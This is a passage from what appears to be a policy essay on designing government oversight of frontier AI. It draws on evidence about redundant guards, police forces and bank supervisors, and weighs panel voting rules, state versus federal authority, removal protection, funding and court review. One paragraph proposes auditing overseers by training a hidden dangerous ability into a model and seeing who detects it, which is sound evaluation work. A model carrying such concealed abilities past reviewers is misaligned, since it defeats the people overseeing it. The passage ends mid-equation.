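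An overseer may examine models less carefully when others also examine them, and so miss more dangerous models without blocking fewer safe ones. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that have their own aims and choose how hard to work. In this model, duplication can help a legislature whose aims differ from the agencies', but it helps less if even one agency roughly shares the legislature's aims. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each would rather let another do the work. If the legislature can take the task away from an agency, it may not need a second one.

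The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. More guards meant more chances of hiring a traitor. Each guard might assume the others would respond to an attack, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

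In Sagan's illustration of the shirking problem, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84 per cent of attacks, four stop 76 per cent and six stop none.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on subtracting the effect of each extra guard. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection rises above 90 per cent and never collapses. Bunn also noted that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes a traitor easier to contain. No public data showed which curve was right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms,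 but a simulation cannot supply the missing data.

Shirking threatens some voting rules more than others. If each of three overseers holds a veto, each one's miss rate would have to rise from 30 to about 67 per cent before the panel released as many dangerous models as one careful overseer. Under the majority rule, a rise to about 36 per cent is enough. A drafter who chooses a majority rule therefore has more reason to check that every member does the work. One way is to make each overseer record a signed judgment, with reasons, before seeing the others'.

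Bunn suggested using mock attacks at nuclear sites to collect data on how guard forces of different sizes perform. To test AI overseers in a similar way, an independent team could train a hidden dangerous ability into a model, submit it for review and see which overseers find it. Repeated tests would show how often each overseer fails and how often they fail together, which this section has had to assume. The tests would work best if overseers could not tell which models were part of a test, unlike guards, who Bunn notes always know when a mock attack is under way.

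### Choosing a rule

For most models that the developer can switch off, requiring two of three overseers to approve release is a sensible rule. It tolerates one overseer honestly but wrongly approving or refusing a release, and it prevents one official with a grudge from blocking a release alone. The rule is weak when a member is captured, so the law should let the overseers suspend a model after release if new evidence appears.

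The case for vetoes is strongest for highly capable open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. The worst problem here is a hostile official with a veto. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better documented than any case of a US official approving an AI model as a favour, so a drafter should not assume that a veto will be used honestly. With five capable overseers, requiring four to approve would be a better rule. At the error rates given earlier, this rule wrongly releases 3 per cent of dangerous models, about the same as three vetoes, but wrongly blocks 26 per cent of safe ones instead of 49. If one member always approves, wrongful releases rise only to 8 per cent. If one always blocks, 41 per cent of safe models still get through, whereas three vetoes would let none through.

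Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so five capable overseers may be hard to find. If there are only three, the law could keep the vetoes for open-weight models but require written reasons for a veto, as for refusing a licence, and let the developer appeal.

A law could require each overseer's approval for a release or allow the release unless an overseer objects. Sah and Stiglitz showed that such rules are equivalent if coordination costs nothing, but they differ when an overseer is absent. If Congress never funds one of the three offices, requiring approval would block every release, while allowing releases without objection would leave the other two offices in charge. The law should follow the same default as for missed deadlines, requiring approval for open-weight models and allowing other releases unless an overseer objects.

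Any one overseer should be able to publish a warning or refer an incident to a court, provided genuine secrets are protected, even though vetoing a release should take more than one. If each of three officials has a 30 per cent chance of burying a report, independently of the others, the chance that all three bury it is less than 3 per cent. A false alarm also does less damage than a wrongful block, because the developer can answer it in public while its model stays on sale.

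## Centralized and polycentric oversight compared

A panel of overseers works under one law, which fixes how many members must agree. Government oversight of AI is mostly split among separate authorities. California, the US federal government and the European Union each have their own laws, staff and voters, and any of them can act against a developer without asking the others. A drafter has to decide whether to keep this polycentric design or give one body the final say. The best field evidence comes from American police forces and banks, and at first the findings from the two seem to conflict.

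### Small police forces and large ones

From the late 1960s, national commissions urged American cities and suburbs to merge their police forces. Some wanted to cut the number of agencies in a metropolitan area by as much as 90 per cent. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues noticed that none of the main proposals cited evidence that bigger forces did better. They tested this by comparing similar neighbourhoods served by forces of different sizes.

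Their first study, published in 1973, took advantage of Indianapolis's merger with the surrounding Marion County, in which some towns in the county kept their own services, as Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution* recounts. Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* summarises this and similar studies of white, middle-class areas. It reports that police forces serving fewer than 20,000 people provided better service than those serving 200,000 or more, at similar or lower cost.

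Ostrom and Whitaker then tried a harder comparison, between two poor, independent Black villages near Chicago (Phoenix and East Chicago Heights) and three neighbourhoods inside the city with similar residents. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police, while the city spent about fourteen times as much on each neighbourhood. Chicago's recruits trained for 31 weeks. Village officers had little formal training, and the part-timers earned $1.60 an hour.

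About 500 residents reported their experiences, including whether they had been victims of crime, and rated the police. The villages did better on three of the seven measures of experience and four of the eight ratings of the service, and about the same on the rest. Their inexpensive forces may have done so well because the villages had one elected trustee for fewer than 1,000 residents, while Chicago had one city council member for more than 65,000.

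The small forces also had serious weaknesses. Their patrol cars spent long periods out of use because repairs were expensive, and their best officers left for neighbouring towns that paid more. One village had long been known as a speed trap, and until recently traffic fines had provided most of its police budget. Many of the drivers who paid presumably lived elsewhere and had no vote in the village.

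Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976), in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery*, studied more than 1,400 police agencies in 80 metropolitan areas. Departments with ten or fewer officers assigned nearly all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56 per cent on average. At 10 p.m., a typical department of 5 to 20 officers had at least a fifth of them on the street, compared with about an eighth in a typical large department.

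Larger and more specialised agencies did the work that needed expensive equipment. Only 83 agencies ran crime laboratories for all 80 areas, and nearly half of them were state agencies. The two villages relied on the county sheriff for laboratory work and investigations. According to Reason, Ostrom accepted that a single laboratory might serve a large region, but preferred that it contract with many small departments rather than belong to a big one.

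AI oversight includes some work that suits a central body and some that suits many separate offices. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, like running a crime laboratory, requires scarce expertise and expensive equipment. Hearing from a worried employee, or from a hospital whose computers an AI agent has attacked, is more like police patrol. It would make sense to have one well-funded testing institute and many offices that can receive complaints and ask the institute for help.

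The police studies are weaker evidence for having several overseers check the same decision, because agencies that shared territory usually divided the work. A town's officers might patrol until midnight and the county sheriff afterwards, or the state police might take the motorways. Ostrom and colleagues found very little real duplication. Residents are also good judges of whether the police come when called, but they could not rate an AI overseer on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

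Overseers can also lose their independence gradually. *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system* (Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili, 2015) reports that the community policing programmes that later spread across the US have been generally ineffective. It attributes this to dealings between federal, state and local agencies that put federal priorities ahead of those of residents. A state AI office that depends on federal money could also come to put federal priorities first, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

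### Two supervisors for the same bank

State-chartered banks in the US are supervised by both their state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law led the state and federal supervisors to take turns examining most of these banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns followed a schedule, a bank could not choose the easier examiner, and banks should have been in no worse condition on average when federal examiners arrived than when state examiners did.

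Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners from 1996 to 2010. Both applied the same rules and rated banks from 1 (best) to 5, but federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades. State examiners then undid some of the effect by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

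After a federal examination, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits. Some began adjusting their accounts about two quarters before the federal examiners were due. Lending grew at the same rate whether or not the examiners were federal, so the stricter federal supervision did not visibly reduce lending, at least in the short run.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. A bank was also more likely to get into severe trouble later if the state had rated it much more generously than the federal agency had. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the two ratings was associated with a 40 per cent increase in that likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

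The study found no support for corruption as the explanation for leniency. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter. The strongest predictor of leniency was local unemployment, probably because state officials wanted to protect jobs and lending. States that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient. Rules that guard only against bribes and job offers would therefore miss an honest official who goes easy on a company because it employs local voters.

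The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected to an early draft of the study, arguing that state and federal examiners cooperate so closely that a rating often can't be attributed to one of them (CSBS 2012). That describes some examinations, but cooperation should make their ratings more alike, so it does not explain the gap.

CSBS argued more convincingly that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. The largest banks that taxpayers rescued had federal supervisors, who had never classed them as problem banks. In November 2008, Citigroup still had a liquidity rating of 3, even though its federal supervisor was close to having to shut its national banks for lack of funds. A central overseer may be strict with small firms but lenient with very large ones, which include most frontier AI developers.

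The 1994 change also shows the difference between adding a second overseer and having two overseers take turns. Many banks had previously faced both supervisors at every examination. When the supervisors began to alternate, these banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a sign of weaker oversight. Suppose a strict examiner finds 80 per cent of hidden problems and a lenient one finds 40 per cent. If both examine a bank independently, they find 88 per cent between them. If they take turns, they find an average of 60 per cent, which is less than the strict examiner would find alone.

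### Banks that chose their supervisor

The rotation stopped a bank from choosing who examined it next, but a bank could still change its charter, the licence that determines which agencies supervise it. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, planned to move $88.9 billion of assets from a national bank charter to a savings bank, or thrift, charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which some people considered more tolerant, would then supervise it. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, one of Countrywide's existing supervisors had been looking harder at its property appraisals, and the other disliked a risky type of mortgage that it sold.

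The OTS had a reason to welcome banks, because it was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that the OTS and the main supervisor of national banks were reluctant to do anything that might make a bank switch regulators and take its fees elsewhere. The center is an advocacy group that wanted to overhaul the system, but the incentive it describes also made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient.

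Washington Mutual, another thrift under the OTS, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history. Congressional investigators largely blamed delays caused by inconsistent oversight. The FDIC, which had been quarrelling with the OTS about the bank, stood to lose its entire insurance fund if no buyer appeared. But it was little help as a second overseer because it had only backup powers and could not overrule the OTS.

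These cases are limited evidence. Charter changes were uncommon among the banks in the rotation study, and Washington Mutual had problems besides its supervisor. But states with more lenient examiners attracted more new banks, as one would expect if banks prefer an easier supervisor.

Having several overseers is an advantage when the people at risk can switch between them, but a danger when the company being overseen can do so. This distinction reconciles the police and banking evidence. The residents of Phoenix elected the people who ran their police and suffered when the police did badly, whereas Countrywide chose the agency that would judge its mortgages.

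In this respect AI is closer to banking, since developers can relocate and most of the people at risk from their models can't. Legislators can partly solve this by making a law apply wherever a company offers its model or causes harm, instead of where it is headquartered. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so a developer can escape it only by giving up its European customers. The prospect of losing customers does not deter a developer that publishes its model's weights and has no customers.

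### One body for the world, or a network

The same choice arises internationally. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for an international AI body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared that idea with the history of other international bodies. A central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work, and if well designed, it could discourage countries and companies from taking each issue to whichever forum suits them. But it might also be slow and brittle, and it would have to choose between strict rules that keep countries out and weak rules that achieve little. They concluded that a good central body could be better than fragmentation, but that being locked into a bad one could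 be worse.

In the Brookings paper *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues prefer a loose network of governments, standards bodies and expert groups. They expect AI to change too fast for any one organisation to follow, and they think some duplication is useful because it lets people try several approaches and see which fail. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and routes data around broken connections.

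The analogy with the internet is persuasive for sharing research, writing standards and comparing test methods. For stopping a dangerous release, it counts against polycentric oversight, because a network that routes around a broken connection will also route around a refusal. If nine countries refuse to let a developer publish a model's weights and the tenth allows it, people in all ten can download them. Kerry and colleagues concede that engineers had to add security to the internet afterwards, and that no broad agreement on military AI is possible until the US and China agree.

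Tarko (2021), in *Self-Governance, Robust Political Economy, and the Reform of Public Administration*, offers a way to work out how many people or governments should have to agree to a decision. He builds on Buchanan and Tullock, who distinguished two costs. External costs are the harm a decision does to people who had no say in it or disagreed with it. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more people take part, external costs fall and decision-making costs rise, so the best arrangement is the one with the lowest total.

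Suppose that n governments must agree, that external costs are 100/n and that decision-making costs are 4n. The total is lowest at 40, when five governments take part. If the potential harm to outsiders is 16 times as large, external costs become 1,600/n and the best number rises to 20. The more a decision endangers people elsewhere, the more it is worth spending on wider agreement. (The example leaves out the danger of waiting while 20 governments negotiate.)

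Tarko concludes that US agencies over-regulate private goods such as medicine, under-regulate public goods, for instance by allowing too much pollution, and are usually too centralized. Preventing an AI catastrophe is a public good, since it protects people who never bought the model, so his second conclusion suggests that governments will do too little of it. Although he finds most agencies too centralized, his method supports handling this danger at a high level of government rather than leaving it to the US states. The first step in his method is to find out how far the harm can spread, and harm from stolen or published weights can spread everywhere.

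Some activists would decentralise much further than Tarko and give authority over AI to the communities it affects. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* gives several reasons to expect trouble. It is often unclear who belongs to the community. The people who attend its meetings are usually activists, academics and professionals, so an organised minority can take control. Communities also lack the money and legal authority to build computing systems, set shared standards or settle disputes with each other.

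The institute's alternative comes from Ostrom's work on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that lasting arrangements often had several layers. In Valencia, associations of farmers share out the water in each canal, and a tribunal that has met on Thursdays for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. For AI, doctors' professional bodies might judge medical tools and insurers might charge more for careless use, while governments would handle the security of frontier models' weights and the thresholds for dangerous abilities.

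This division suits a weak central overseer, who would not have to know how cancer specialists use a chatbot. One flaw, identified in a reader's comment below the essay, is that members of a profession may call AI unsafe to protect their jobs, whereas Ostrom's farmers wanted the water to last. Professional bodies are better suited to providing evidence of harm in their own field than to making the final decision on whether the public may use a model.

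### From overriding state laws to building on them

In the US, the argument has been about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump pursued the same goal with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The president also asked advisers to draft legislation that would replace conflicting state laws with a national standard.

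An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and a threat to withhold broadband money. Both let officials choose their targets. An honest official might pick the laws that most obstruct useful AI, while a self-serving one could go after states governed by the other party and ignore similar laws elsewhere. The funding threat is also the kind of federal pressure that Boettke and colleagues blame for weakening local policing.

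New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 still became law after the order. In September, the coalition that wrote to Senate leaders asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. By early December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. In a year, the leading proposals had moved from replacing state rules to adding a federal minimum, although Congress had passed none of the three.

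Meanwhile, California acted alone when its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state said its AI safety law did not cover the incident. California could have done little if that law had been the only one available and the office that receives reports had been the only overseer. But the attorney general is elected separately and can sue under other laws without permission from the governor or the federal government.

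The suit also illustrates the risks of letting each centre choose its targets. OpenAI says that California has singled it out. Attorneys general are politicians, and suing a famous company brings them publicity even if the case is weak. But California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before OpenAI loses more than its legal costs and some reputation, which makes the power to sue much less dangerous than letting the same official withhold a licence. Suing is also a slow remedy, since this suit came four months after the attack.

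A broadly worded federal law could have prevented the suit. If Congress overrode every state rule "relating to" AI, for example, OpenAI could argue that California can no longer apply even its general laws to an AI company. A drafter who wants to replace only AI-specific rules should say so explicitly.

### What one national rule would gain and lose

Supporters of a single rule usually begin with the cost of compliance, which, like the cost of licences, is hardest on smaller companies. If complying with each state's law cost $3 million a year, complying with 50 such laws would cost $150 million, a quarter of the annual revenue of a $600 million developer. A patchwork of state laws could therefore protect the largest developers from smaller competitors, even if none of them had asked for it.

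Different laws may also conflict. A company can usually obey both by following the stricter one. If Illinois requires an incident report within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, the company can file with both within 72 hours. But if one state required developers to publish a security flaw immediately and another forbade them to publish it until they had repaired it, no company could obey both.

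Expertise is the best-supported argument for centralized oversight. Agarwal and colleagues found that poorly trained state examiners were more lenient, and AI evaluation is a scarcer skill than bank examination. If the US divided its federal AI centre's $10 million budget equally among the states, each would get $200,000 a year, much less than an engineer can earn at a top AI company.

For supporters of state laws, the hardest argument to answer concerns democracy. Developers usually build one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in a large state affects everyone. If California delays a useful model, people in Ohio also wait, though they cannot vote in California. The problem could become much worse if all 50 states had a veto over national release. If each state wrongly blocked 5 per cent of safe models, independently of the others, 92 per cent of safe models would be blocked by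 at least one state.

That is a decisive objection to state vetoes, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require approval before release, and an extra report is far less of a burden than an extra veto. The objection would have more force against the emergency shutdown power that California officials have recommended, because a shutdown in one state could interrupt a service that people use in every state.

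A single national rule would depend on whoever runs the federal government. The federal duty to report large training runs ended with a change of president, and the federal AI centre has since stopped publishing its safety reports. If Congress had already barred the states from acting, they could not have made up for these losses.

States can also test different rules. Congress could compare how many useful reports arrive under a 15-day deadline and under a 72-hour one, and adopt the better deadline nationally. This works only if somebody collects the results in a comparable form, and a federal office with little power could do that.

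The best arguments for centralized and polycentric oversight concern different powers, so a drafter can combine the two. Congress could set a minimum standard for every frontier developer and fund one testing institute that any state can ask for help, as small police forces used the county's laboratory. States could add reporting duties, protect employees and sue over harm. They would have to accept a common form for reports, which would remove much of the cost of the patchwork of state rules, and federal law would override a state rule only where a company could not obey both. Only the few overseers Congress had named for that purpose could block a national release.

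### How each design fails

The table compares a single body that has the final say with several that can act independently.

| Failure | One body | Many bodies |
|---|---|---|
| One captured body | Firms under it face no other check | Others can still act |
| Frozen rules | An outdated rule applies everywhere | Some update early and others can copy them |
| Abuse of power | One official can do great damage | Each can do less, but more officials have the chance |
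| Forum shopping | Possible only by moving abroad | Developers favour lenient bodies, unless the law follows the customer |
| Weakest link | The body's own errors affect everyone | The most lenient body can expose everyone |
| Nobody responsible | The public knows whom to blame | Each may leave the work to another |
| Slow response | Fast if the body is willing, otherwise nothing happens | One can act early, but joint action takes longer |

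How much each failure matters depends on whether anyone can withdraw a model after its release. If a company runs the model on its own computers, a lenient regulator in one place does limited damage, because another can restrict the service in its own market or take the company to court. The most worrying failures are then capture and abuse of power, and both are reasons to have many oversight bodies.

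When a single release can harm everyone, the weakest overseer matters much more. Suppose a developer can publish a dangerous model's weights from any of ten jurisdictions, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of allowing it. The chance that at least one allows it is 65 per cent. Ten governments deciding independently create, by default, a rule that nobody would deliberately choose, under which one approval out of ten is enough.

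Now suppose one body covers all ten jurisdictions and catches 70 per cent of dangerous models when it is honest, but none when a developer has captured it. The table shows the chance that a dangerous model is released under each design, including one where the central body sets minimum requirements and the ten jurisdictions can refuse a model it has approved.

| Design | Central body honest | Central body captured |
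|---|---|---|
| Central body alone | 30% | 100% |
| Ten jurisdictions alone | 65% | 65% |
| Central floor plus ten jurisdictions | 20% | 65% |

The central body alone is better than the ten jurisdictions alone unless the chance of capture is above about a half. The floor is at least as good as either in both columns. It does so well partly because the example assumes that the central body and the jurisdictions make mistakes independently. That assumption is optimistic if they all rely on the same test results. A safe model may also be unavailable in some of the ten jurisdictions, or come out later there.

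A minimum standard is useful only if it applies wherever the danger can originate. A federal minimum covers all 50 states, but it does not stop a developer in another country from publishing model weights that Americans can download. Even a fully centralized US regime would be one of many in the world. An international agreement on a short list of releases that no country will permit would therefore do more to reduce the risk from the most permissive country than merging overseers inside the US. The agreement could leave everything else to national law, which would also make it easier for rival governments to sign.

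Forum shopping increases the harm a weak overseer can do, because developers will seek out lenient jurisdictions instead of finding them by chance. Overseers that depend on fees from the companies they attract are the most likely to compete for them, as the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did. Drafters can at least ensure that an AI overseer's budget does not shrink when a developer leaves.

Having many oversight bodies also makes it easier for all of them to do nothing. When OpenAI did not tell the EU AI Office about the RubyGems incident, other governments could reasonably have assumed it was someone else's responsibility. The law can name one office to lead the response to each incident and require it to report publicly what it has done. The others should keep their own power to investigate, so that they can still pursue a case if the lead office ignores it.

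## Rules that bind the overseer

If one overseer ignores a case, others can take it up, but all of them can be pressured through their bosses, budgets and career prospects. Legislators have various safeguards that protect officials from pressure and restrain those who behave badly without being pressured. A bad overseer can evade most of these safeguards, and each has some drawback even when the overseer is good.

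### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

A fixed term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct, guards against a president who would replace an honest overseer with a pliant one, but it also keeps bad overseers in office. In the worked example, licensing costs 7.71 more per model under a self-serving official than under a competent one. At 18 models a year, keeping a self-serving official instead of a competent one for three years costs about 416, and keeping a competent official instead of a self-serving one saves the same amount. Protection is therefore worth having only if presidents are more likely to fire good overseers than bad ones.

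The US Supreme Court has largely taken this choice away from Congress. In March 2025, President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging any of the faults that the statute required for removal. On 29 June 2026, the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the statute's protection against removal was unconstitutional, because officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will. The six-to-three decision overruled a precedent from 1935.

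According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Supreme Court counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power, so an agency that licensed AI models would almost certainly exercise that power. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim.

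An agency that exercises no executive power may still fall outside the rule. A testing institute that examined models by agreement, published its results and issued no orders would have the best chance of keeping a director protected from removal, though that argument is untried. Congress could also place the institute in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only through Congress. An institute there could investigate and publish its findings but could not issue licenses or impose fines.

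The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes for agencies that can block a model. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to block a release. A vindictive president then needs the vote of at least one of the other two members to block it. Firing those two doesn't help until the Senate confirms replacements, provided the statute requires four votes rather than four-fifths of the remaining members. But a president who wants no oversight can fire members until the commission is unable to act. The harm depends on whether the law treats an undecided application as approved or refused.

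### Money and careers

Annual appropriations let a legislature discipline a bad overseer, but lobbyists can use the same process to get a good overseer's budget cut. Fees make the overseer depend on the companies that pay them. A better option is a levy on every frontier developer that sells in the country, at a rate fixed in statute. If those developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a rate of 0.05 per cent would raise $50 million a year, five times what the US centre for evaluating AI models receives. However, the legislature would lose some of its power to discipline an agency that wasted the money.

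A hostile agency head can also refuse the agency's funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress cannot withhold its funding, but in February 2025 its acting director declined to take the next payment. An AI statute should make payments automatic and require a minimum amount of work, such as the number of evaluations that the agency must recheck.

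Higher pay helps the agency attract knowledgeable staff and makes them less easily tempted, although a bad director can give the best-paid posts to friends. A cooling-off period bars officials from working for the companies they oversaw for a year or two after they leave. It is meant to stop them from trading approvals for jobs, but it also makes recruitment harder, because engineers who expect to return to industry may not join. The agency could pay people while they wait, but paying ten departing officials a year $200,000 each would use a fifth of the US centre's current budget. A determined official can also get around the ban by joining the developer's law firm or main investor.

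Evidence from banking gives little support for a broad ban on overseers taking industry jobs, since states whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter. A ban makes most sense for the few people who sign decisions, while testers could remain free to move. It should cover jobs with the developer's advisers and large investors as well as with the developer itself.

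### Written reasons and inspectors general

A duty to publish reasons makes favours and grudges easier to detect, because outsiders can compare how the agency treated similar cases. Publishing them takes time, and the agency has to keep some details secret. A bad official can also act first and come up with reasons later. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire rationale for its measures against Anthropic was in a four-page memorandum. Officials wrote it after two of the three disputed actions, the court found. A statute can stop an agency from defending an order on grounds it did not record when it acted.

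Officials can also avoid giving reasons by never issuing an order. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how agencies stop updating their rules when the procedures for doing so are slow and legally risky, and turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 after a government request, so there was no published order to challenge. The agency should therefore have to log every request to delay or restrict a model, publish the log after a set period, and take no action against a developer for declining.

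Inspectors general investigate an agency from inside, with access to its files. They can find abuses that outsiders would miss, such as an official using safety reports to spy for a favoured company. Under a good overseer, they take up staff time and may make officials too cautious. A bad agency head can withhold files from them, and a president can fire them. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. If an inspector's findings went to Congress and the agency head at the same time, firing the inspector would at least come too late to suppress them.

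### Expiry dates and thresholds that move

An expiry date guards against powers that outlive their purpose, but a good regime can also lapse because legislators are busy or divided. If a law needs renewal every four years and Congress fails to renew it one time in five, it has only about an even chance of surviving three renewals, so companies can wait for it to lapse.

When a power is about to expire, officials who want to keep it can warn of disaster. In 2008 Congress created Section 702, a large foreign surveillance programme, with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 despite findings that officials had searched its data improperly. Legislators can better judge whether to renew a power if they first receive a public record of how officials used it. Expiry suits some powers more than others. A power to block AI releases could lapse while the duty to report incidents continued,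 so if Congress deadlocked over renewal, only the less dangerous of the two would remain.

Reporting thresholds go out of date while the law that sets them stays in force. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a self-serving official could use that flexibility to exempt a friend.

A formula in the statute would leave less room for favours, but it could lower the compute threshold too quickly. If the formula halved the threshold every eight months, the threshold would be 64 times lower after four years. If developers' efficiency had doubled only every 16 months, the threshold should have been only eight times lower, and the law would cover many harmless models. A sensible compromise is to let the formula run unless the agency publishes a correction, with evidence, that applies to every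 developer. If the agency does nothing, the threshold will be somewhat wrong, but it won't stay at its original level.

### How closely a court should look

Most of these safeguards rely on a judge to enforce them. Under deferential review, the judge asks whether the agency's decision was reasonable on the evidence it had, and may uphold a decision the judge would not have made. Under de novo review, the judge decides afresh and gives the agency's opinion no special weight. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, US courts have decided afresh what most statutes mean, but they still tend to defer on facts and predictions, especially about national security.

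The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows how much courts can excuse when they defer to an overseer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the department could simply stop buying the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

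In September, a majority of the court upheld the designation, accepting the department's wish for "a clean break" over a slower inquiry into each use of Claude. Bot Mutiny recounts that the majority also held that the statute's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions were no defence. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case.

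The judge in San Francisco compared the department's stated fear of sabotage with its conduct. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the department was still pursuing a contract with the company. The judge concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic and did not expect sabotage.

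Neither court reconsidered from scratch whether Claude was a danger, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling under its narrower statute. Therefore, the cases are only a rough guide to what closer review would change.

Closer review can also overturn more justified orders, because judges know less about AI than a competent agency does. Suppose a deferential court overturns 20 per cent of vindictive orders and 5 per cent of justified ones, while a court that decides afresh overturns 80 per cent of vindictive orders and 20 per cent of justified ones. Letting a vindictive order stand does 4 units of harm if it delays a safe model for three months, and overturning a justified order does 100. On these invented figures, deference does less harm unless more than about 86 per cent of orders are vindictive. If a vindictive order instead keeps a safe model off the market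 for years, doing 40 units of harm, fresh review does less harm once about 38 per cent of orders are vindictive.

Fresh review also takes time, since the court has to hear experts and examine evidence. If an order has no force until the court rules, a developer can publish a dangerous model's weights in the meantime. But if the order takes effect immediately, a vindictive agency can punish a developer for months, even if the court eventually overturns it.

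### An emergency order that lapses

A law could let the agency block a model immediately, but only for 14 days and only if it gives a written reason tied to a listed hazard. The order would then lapse unless a court, reviewing the case afresh, found that the hazard was probably real and that no narrower order would deal with it. Similarly, a restraining order that a US federal court issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days.

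If a three-month delay counts as a loss of 4, as before, a vindictive official acting without a judge's help could inflict a loss of at most about 0.6. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would have lapsed after 14 days, on 26 June. The department lifted the last of its controls on 30 June anyway, so the rule would have saved only a few days. Its larger benefit would have been to make officials show a judge their evidence.

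Several details decide whether this works:

- The agency should not be able to issue a second order on the same facts.
- The limit has to cover orders under other laws. After Anthropic won in San Francisco, a Pentagon official announced that the company was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported, presumably because the second designation remained in force.
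- Judges need security clearance to see classified evidence and an expert who does not work for the agency.
- For open-weight models, the court should be able to extend the order once while it decides, because the developer could otherwise publish the weights on the fifteenth day.

Court review of this kind does not help when an overseer ignores a danger, because there is no order to review. The law could let a second overseer or a state attorney general ask the court for the same emergency order.

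### When the next government inherits the rules

A government that expects to lose power should ask what its successor could do with the system it leaves behind. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this problem for governments that use AI in their own administration. To make the AI's output legally defensible, officials build a stable procedure that passes or flags each proposed action. Under the next government, officials can redraft an abusive action until it passes, and so appear to follow the law.

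Repetition makes this much easier. If each draft has a 2 per cent chance of both passing and achieving what the official wants, ten drafts give an 18 per cent chance of success, and 200 drafts give 98 per cent. Human staff asked to write 200 versions might refuse or tell a journalist.

In Peterson's main equation, the chance that an abusive successor succeeds is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × exp(−μ₀ − η·x·s)

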